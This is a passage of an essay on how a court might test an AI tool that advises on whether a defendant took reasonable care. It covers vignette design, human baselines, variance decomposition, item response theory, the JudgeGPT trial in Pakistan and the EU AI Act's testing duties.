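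But grading reasons can't fully replace grading verdicts. Juries rarely explain themselves, so for much of negligence law there are no official reasons to compare with a model's. And *MoReBench* gives credit for good reasoning towards either conclusion, which a court can't always do. In *Deleon*, a model that analysed ordinary meaning carefully but missed the court's precedents would still have decided the case wrongly.

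## A test design that takes context into account

A test for legal use therefore has to start from the law the court applies. Suppose a state court is considering a tool that reads the facts a judge has found and advises whether the defendant took reasonable care. The tool, its cases and any figures described as invented are hypothetical.

### The use and the target

Before anyone writes a test case, the court has to decide how it will use the answers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes advice from the institute's French counterpart to decide first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Here, a trial judge sitting without a jury in cases about accidents on business premises would read the tool's advice before writing a judgment. The court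 will adopt the tool only if relevant facts change its advice in the right direction and irrelevant facts hardly change it.

The court also has to choose between lay opinion, judges' practice and the law as enacted. For reasonable care, it makes sense to combine enacted law with lay opinion. The state's law determines which facts count and in which direction, but seldom how much each one counts. Juries usually make that judgment, so the answers of people eligible for jury service are a sensible guide. They can't serve as an answer key, because people also respond to legally irrelevant facts.

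### The lawyers' list

Six negligence lawyers separately list the facts that should and shouldn't change the verdict. Three of them mostly represent injured people, and three mostly represent defendants. Their combined list for a case where a customer slips on a shop's icy steps might begin like this.

| Change to the case | Finding that the owner was careless |
|---|---|
| The ice had been there since early morning, not for ten minutes | More likely |
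| The owner had salt by the door, instead of none | More likely |
| Most neighbouring shops had cleared their steps, instead of few | More likely |
| The owner is rude, instead of friendly | No change |
| The customer broke a hip, instead of bruising a knee | No change |

The last row is there because the law judges the owner's care by what they could have foreseen, but the outcome swayed people in the hindsight experiment described earlier.

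The lawyers will disagree about some facts. Those go on a separate list, and the court reports how the tool responds to them without counting the responses for or against it. The court should publish all the lists before anyone runs the tool. Otherwise, someone could see the tool respond to a fact and then decide that the fact was relevant.

### Writing the cases

The stories have to be new, so that the tool can't have memorised them. Each has four versions, made by varying one relevant fact and one irrelevant fact in two ways each. In the story of the icy steps, the ice has been there for ten minutes or since early morning, and the owner is friendly or rude. Both versions of a fact should be about equally long, so that length can't explain a change of verdict.

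The tool judges every version in four formats. Two are yes-or-no questions, one about whether the owner took reasonable care and the other about whether the owner failed to. The third is a choice between two lettered options in alternating order. The fourth is the written advice a judge would actually receive, which a lawyer sorts into a verdict. The tool answers three times in each format, in a fresh session each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on tests that models score, also uses three runs, because a design with a single run can't measure its own noise floor. With 440 stories, the total is

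440 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 21,120 answers.

Getting the model's answers costs little. One experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used 50,760 model calls, which cost about $12. If each answer about a legal case cost a hundred times as much, the court would still pay only about $500. Writing 440 stories and having lawyers check them would cost far more. Ten near-copies of each of 44 plots would add much less information than 440 separate stories, because near-copies tend to produce the same verdict.

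### The human baseline

People need to judge only a sample of the cases. If 60 stories have four versions each and 50 people judge every version, the test requires 12,000 answers, or 600 people giving 20 each. Nobody should see more than one version of the same story.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. The court should do the same, and assign people to the different formats at random. The framework also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That requirement suits its purpose of measuring abilities that schooling develops, but the court should also include people who never finished high school, because American juries do.

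*GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of 1,200 dilemmas about whether to follow a norm, depart from it or refer the matter upwards, is a recent example of such a baseline. Seven people judged each scenario under the same instructions as the models. Dummy scenarios told them which option to choose, which caught participants who weren't reading. Seven answers per scenario are enough for an average over many scenarios, but they say little about how people divide on any one of them. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error is

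√(0.25 / 7) = 0.19,

or 19 percentage points. With 50 people it is 7 points. A larger panel also makes up for disagreement between its members. In one of Messing's datasets, nine people agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, but the average of all nine had a reliability of 0.85.

Some weeks later, 200 of the participants should judge ten of the same cases again, unchanged. If a court learned that the tool reverses its answer in 6 percent of cases, it would need these repeat answers to tell whether people are more consistent. Some participants will remember their first answers, so the test will probably underestimate how often people change their judgments.

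*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has a useful list for reporting the results, although it covers tests of chemical and biological risks. Evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, evaluators should explain why.

### The version the court will use

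After criticizing chatbots, Waldon and colleagues give legal interpreters a five-point checklist: use open models, document the settings, use several models and prompts, verify specific claims in the output, and recruit experts. By experts they mean linguists, because the paper is about the meaning of words. For reasonable care, the experts are the negligence lawyers.

The settings that Waldon and colleagues want recorded include the model's exact name and release date, the temperature, every prompt and reply, the maximum length of a reply, and how much earlier conversation the model takes into account. A tight length limit can affect the verdict because it favours whichever answer takes fewer words. They prefer open models partly because the opposing party can then question the same model under the same conditions.

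The court should test the complete tool, including its hidden instructions and any legal database it searches, and test it again after every update. Repeated runs are still necessary with the temperature set to zero, since Messing cites work in which computing infrastructure alone shifted results by up to nine percentage points at that setting. In new guidance, an international network of government AI institutes also advises evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry's summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). However, the guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret its results, which are the hardest parts of the court's task.

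Waldon and colleagues would probably object to the tool itself. They think judges shouldn't ask a model directly what a legal text means, but could use one to find arguments they have overlooked. Variation between answers helps with finding arguments, but a tool that recommends a verdict has to be much more consistent.

### Splitting the variation in verdicts

The table gives invented results for the icy steps in one format. Each figure is the share of runs in which the tool finds the owner careless.

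| | Friendly owner | Rude owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ice there for ten minutes | 10% | 20% |
| Ice there since early morning | 80% | 90% |

The overall average is 50 percent, so a yes-or-no verdict has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which divides exactly into three parts.

- Relevant fact: the averages for the two rows are 0.15 and 0.85, each 0.35 from the overall average, so this part is 0.35² = 0.1225.
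- Irrelevant fact: the averages for the two columns are 0.45 and 0.55, so this part is 0.05² = 0.0025.
- Repetition: a cell with a share of p has a variance of p × (1 − p) between runs, and the average over the four cells is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.125.

How long the ice had been there therefore accounts for 49 percent of the variation, the owner's manner for 1 percent, and chance differences between runs for 50 percent. The same method works with several formats and hundreds of stories. With real data, the analyst also has to allow for error, because three runs give only a rough estimate of each share. The next table shows invented results for two tools on the full test. If a fact or format matters more in some stories than in others, the table includes that variation in the share for that fact or format.

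| Source of variation | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between stories | 40% | 24% |
| Relevant facts | 40% | 12% |
| Irrelevant facts | 1% | 12% |
| Question format | 3% | 32% |
| Repetition | 16% | 20% |

In a good tool, the first two parts are large and the other three are small. Tool A comes close, although its verdicts might vary too much between runs for a court. Tool B's verdicts depend more on how someone asks the question than on the legally relevant facts.

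These percentages don't show whether a fact makes the tool judge the owner more or less careless. A tool that judged the owner less careless the longer the ice had been there would have just as large a share for relevant facts. The court therefore also needs the average effect of each fact, with its sign, to compare with the lawyers' list and the human baseline. A large share for differences between stories is not always a good result, because stories differ in irrelevant ways as well as relevant ones.

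Other researchers split variation similarly. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the difficulty of each question, the effect of the prompt and the variation between runs. It doesn't need to separate relevant from irrelevant facts, because its questions have correct answers. Messing found that the largest source of variation can differ greatly between tasks. When three models classified 141 items as safe or unsafe, 44 percent of the variation came from their disagreements about particular items, and only 4 percent from the wording of the prompt. The insurance study with nine formats suggests that wording has a much larger effect on legal questions, so a court can't rely on percentages from another field.

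Adding cases doesn't make up for sensitivity to format. Format accounts for 32 percent of Tool B's variance, or 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08. If the formats shift every case alike, a test that used one randomly chosen format would estimate how often the tool finds carelessness with a standard error of at least √0.08 = 0.28, or 28 percentage points, whether it had 400 cases or 40,000. Averaging over four formats halves this error.

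Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before spending the main budget. In an experiment with multiple-choice questions, running each question three times wasted two thirds of the calls because repetition added so little. If the court's pilot on 100 stories showed the same small benefit from repetition, the court could run only a subset three times and use the saved calls for more stories.

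Instability can also be a sign of error. On 50 questions that people had judged, Messing found that the more a model's verdict varied across set-ups, the less often it matched the majority's verdict (a correlation of −0.68). This is another reason for the software to refer a case to a person when different wordings produce different verdicts, as described earlier.

### Why 440 stories

Suppose the tool changes its verdict in 5 percent of cases when nothing changes and in 10 percent when the owner becomes rude. To tell these two rates apart, the court needs

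n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

cases in each condition. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The required number depends heavily on the gap. About 140 cases per condition would be enough to tell 5 percent from 15, but 5 percent against 7 would take about 2,200.

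The formula assumes independent samples, with 431 stories for the first rate and another 431 for the second. The court's design uses the same stories for both rates, so it needs fewer in total. If every story that flips by chance also flips when the owner becomes rude, about 155 stories are enough. If the two kinds of flip are unrelated, the design needs about 440, which is the safer choice.

Repeated runs can't replace stories. Suppose the court used 43 stories and ran each comparison ten times, and that flips within a story had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure). The 430 results would carry as much information as

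430 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 78

independent ones. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes between how well a model does on the questions in a test and how well it would do on similar questions. A court needs the second figure, because nobody will sue over the test's own icy steps. It is also the less certain of the two, since the stories are only a sample of the disputes that might arise.

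### A method from exam design

A pupil's exam mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates the two separately. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to "judges" that are models grading summaries, conversations and images. For a court's tool with two possible verdicts, the equation would be

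P(careless) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is how careless the conduct in a case is, on a scale that all formats share. Each format has its own β and α. The higher β is, the more carelessness it takes to produce a finding against the owner, and α measures how sharply the format separates careful from careless conduct.

For a case with θ = 1, a format with α = 2 and β = 0 produces a finding of carelessness in 88 percent of runs. Raising β to 1.5 lowers the figure to 27 percent for the same case. A format with α = 0.2 and β = 0 gives 55 percent, and only 65 percent for a much worse case with θ = 3. A court could correct for a format that is always too strict, but should drop one that barely distinguishes between cases.

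Choi and colleagues check a model's consistency before comparing it with people. This order makes sense because agreement with people means little if a typing error could remove it. They add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt, and require the model to meet two thresholds. Its measurements must vary by less than 10 percent between prompts, and at least 70 percent of the variation in its estimates of quality must reflect real differences rather than estimation error. GPT-4o met both thresholds for three of four qualities of a summary but only one of five qualities of a conversation, so a model that passes on one task may fail on another.

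The method estimates θ from the tool's own answers, so it cannot detect a bias that the tool shows in every format, and such a bias would matter in court. If the tool treated rude owners as more careless in every format, the estimates of θ for rude owners would be higher and the tool would look consistent. Item response theory can therefore help to choose between formats, but only the crossed versions of each story can reveal this bias.

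### What judges do with the advice

Even a tool that passed every test might make a court's decisions worse, because a vignette test doesn't show how judges would use it. Nielsen and colleagues worry that judges will consult models mainly in hard cases, where the models may also be more likely to fail. Suppose a tool is right in 95 percent of easy cases and 70 percent of hard ones (these figures are invented). On a test in which 80 percent of the cases are easy, it scores 90 percent. If 80 percent of the cases in which judges consult it are hard, it will be right only 75 percent of the time.

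Seeing a single answer, even an arbitrary one, can also move a judge's decision towards it. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arbitrary figure affected judges' sentences at least as much as precedent did. The advice could also have no effect on the verdict. They cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided cases first and then asked a model to justify the decision. An accurate model used this way wouldn't correct any mistakes, but it might make them more persuasive.

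Only an experiment with judges can measure these effects. In one fairly cheap version, researchers would give judges realistic case files, as Klerman and Spamann did with the car accident. They would include the tool's advice in some files and deliberately make it wrong in a few of those. The court would then learn how often judges adopt bad advice.

### The JudgeGPT trial

The largest experiment of this kind in real courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges, with the country's judiciary. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of 129,235 judgments and statutes. For each question, the software finds the ten most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the answers cite them in footnotes.

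The trial enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary, and assigned them at random to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in judicial work. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course. The first group was much larger because demand was high and the judicial academy wanted more judges in it.

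Judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT much more, logging in about 56 more times than the control group and sending about 212 more prompts. Judges who received the tool with only the general course logged in about 10 more times than the control group and sent about 25 more prompts. The targeted course also shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are a greater danger. Even so, in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do substantial parts of their own work, such as assessing the right decision or producing the reasoning.

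Mehmood and colleagues also report that a district in which about 20 percent of judges had received the tool and targeted course resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none had, a rise of 6.3 percent. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1 percent, but this drop isn't statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

The evidence for the rise is weaker than you'd expect from a trial this size. Court records cover districts rather than individual judges, so the result comes from comparing districts by the share of their judges in the first wave of targeted training, in March 2024, rather than from comparing the three groups. The control group's course didn't start until 2025. The trial randomized which participating judges went first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that districts with more trained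 judges were already improving faster before the training, which is reassuring, but they have only one year of data after it.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If the other judges' output stayed the same, a 6.3 percent rise for the district means that the trained fifth resolved nearly a third more cases each. Those judges logged in to JudgeGPT fewer than 60 times in 40 weeks, so some of the rise may have another cause.

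The trial provides even weaker evidence on whether the decisions were right. Low appeal rates are a rough guide, and higher courts will take years to rule. The researchers measured the quality of written opinions by having a GPT model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the course. It chose the later opinion about 59 percent of the time for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as with each other (71 and 73 percent). But the trained judges' opinions contained more text that a detector classed as AI-generated, and a GPT model may be biased toward prose that resembles its own.

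A trial of the reasonable-care tool would need to measure the verdicts themselves, and would also face practical problems. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomised trials of AI use. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of tasks and fixed versions of the test software. The reasonable-care tool should also stay unchanged until the trial ends.

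### What European law requires

The European Union will make some testing compulsory. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to particular facts. The reasonable-care tool would clearly qualify. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims. That system gets no exemption because its work is so close to the decision. *Recital 61* of the Act bases the classification on the risks of bias, error and opacity and on the right to a fair trial.

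The duties for such systems begin on 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

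Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds set in advance to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must include the accuracy figures. The court's design would fit these duties well, but the Act sets no maximum flip rate, doesn't require a comparison with people, and doesn't specify which facts count in a negligence case.

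### Who writes the list

The design depends on the lawyers' list, and the test's results can't show whether that list is right. American courts generally make allowance for a defendant's physical disability but not for an adult's mental disability. Lawyers who followed that rule would list a shop owner's dementia as irrelevant, and a tool that judged the owner more leniently because of it would lose marks, even though many people would think the tool was right and the rule unfair.

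Whoever writes the list therefore has real power. A developer would prefer a list that its own product can pass. Insurers and injured people would want different lists, and a panel of three lawyers from each side would argue about what to include. Judges have more authority to decide, but they normally do so in a particular case, after hearing both parties, and an appeal court can correct them. A list settles the question for thousands of future cases without input from anyone involved in them. Publishing the list and letting parties challenge any item would help, as long as the court changed the list and repeated the test whenever a challenge succeeded.

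The pass marks are also a choice. If a tool's verdict changes in 3 percent of cases because the owner is rude, whether the court should accept the tool depends partly on how often judges do the same, and on who is harmed by the errors.

Finally, the law uses a standard for reasonable care partly because nobody can list every relevant fact in advance. Suppose an owner left the steps icy because she was inside helping a customer who was choking. If none of the six lawyers had thought of that, the tool could pass the test and the court still wouldn't know how it would judge her.
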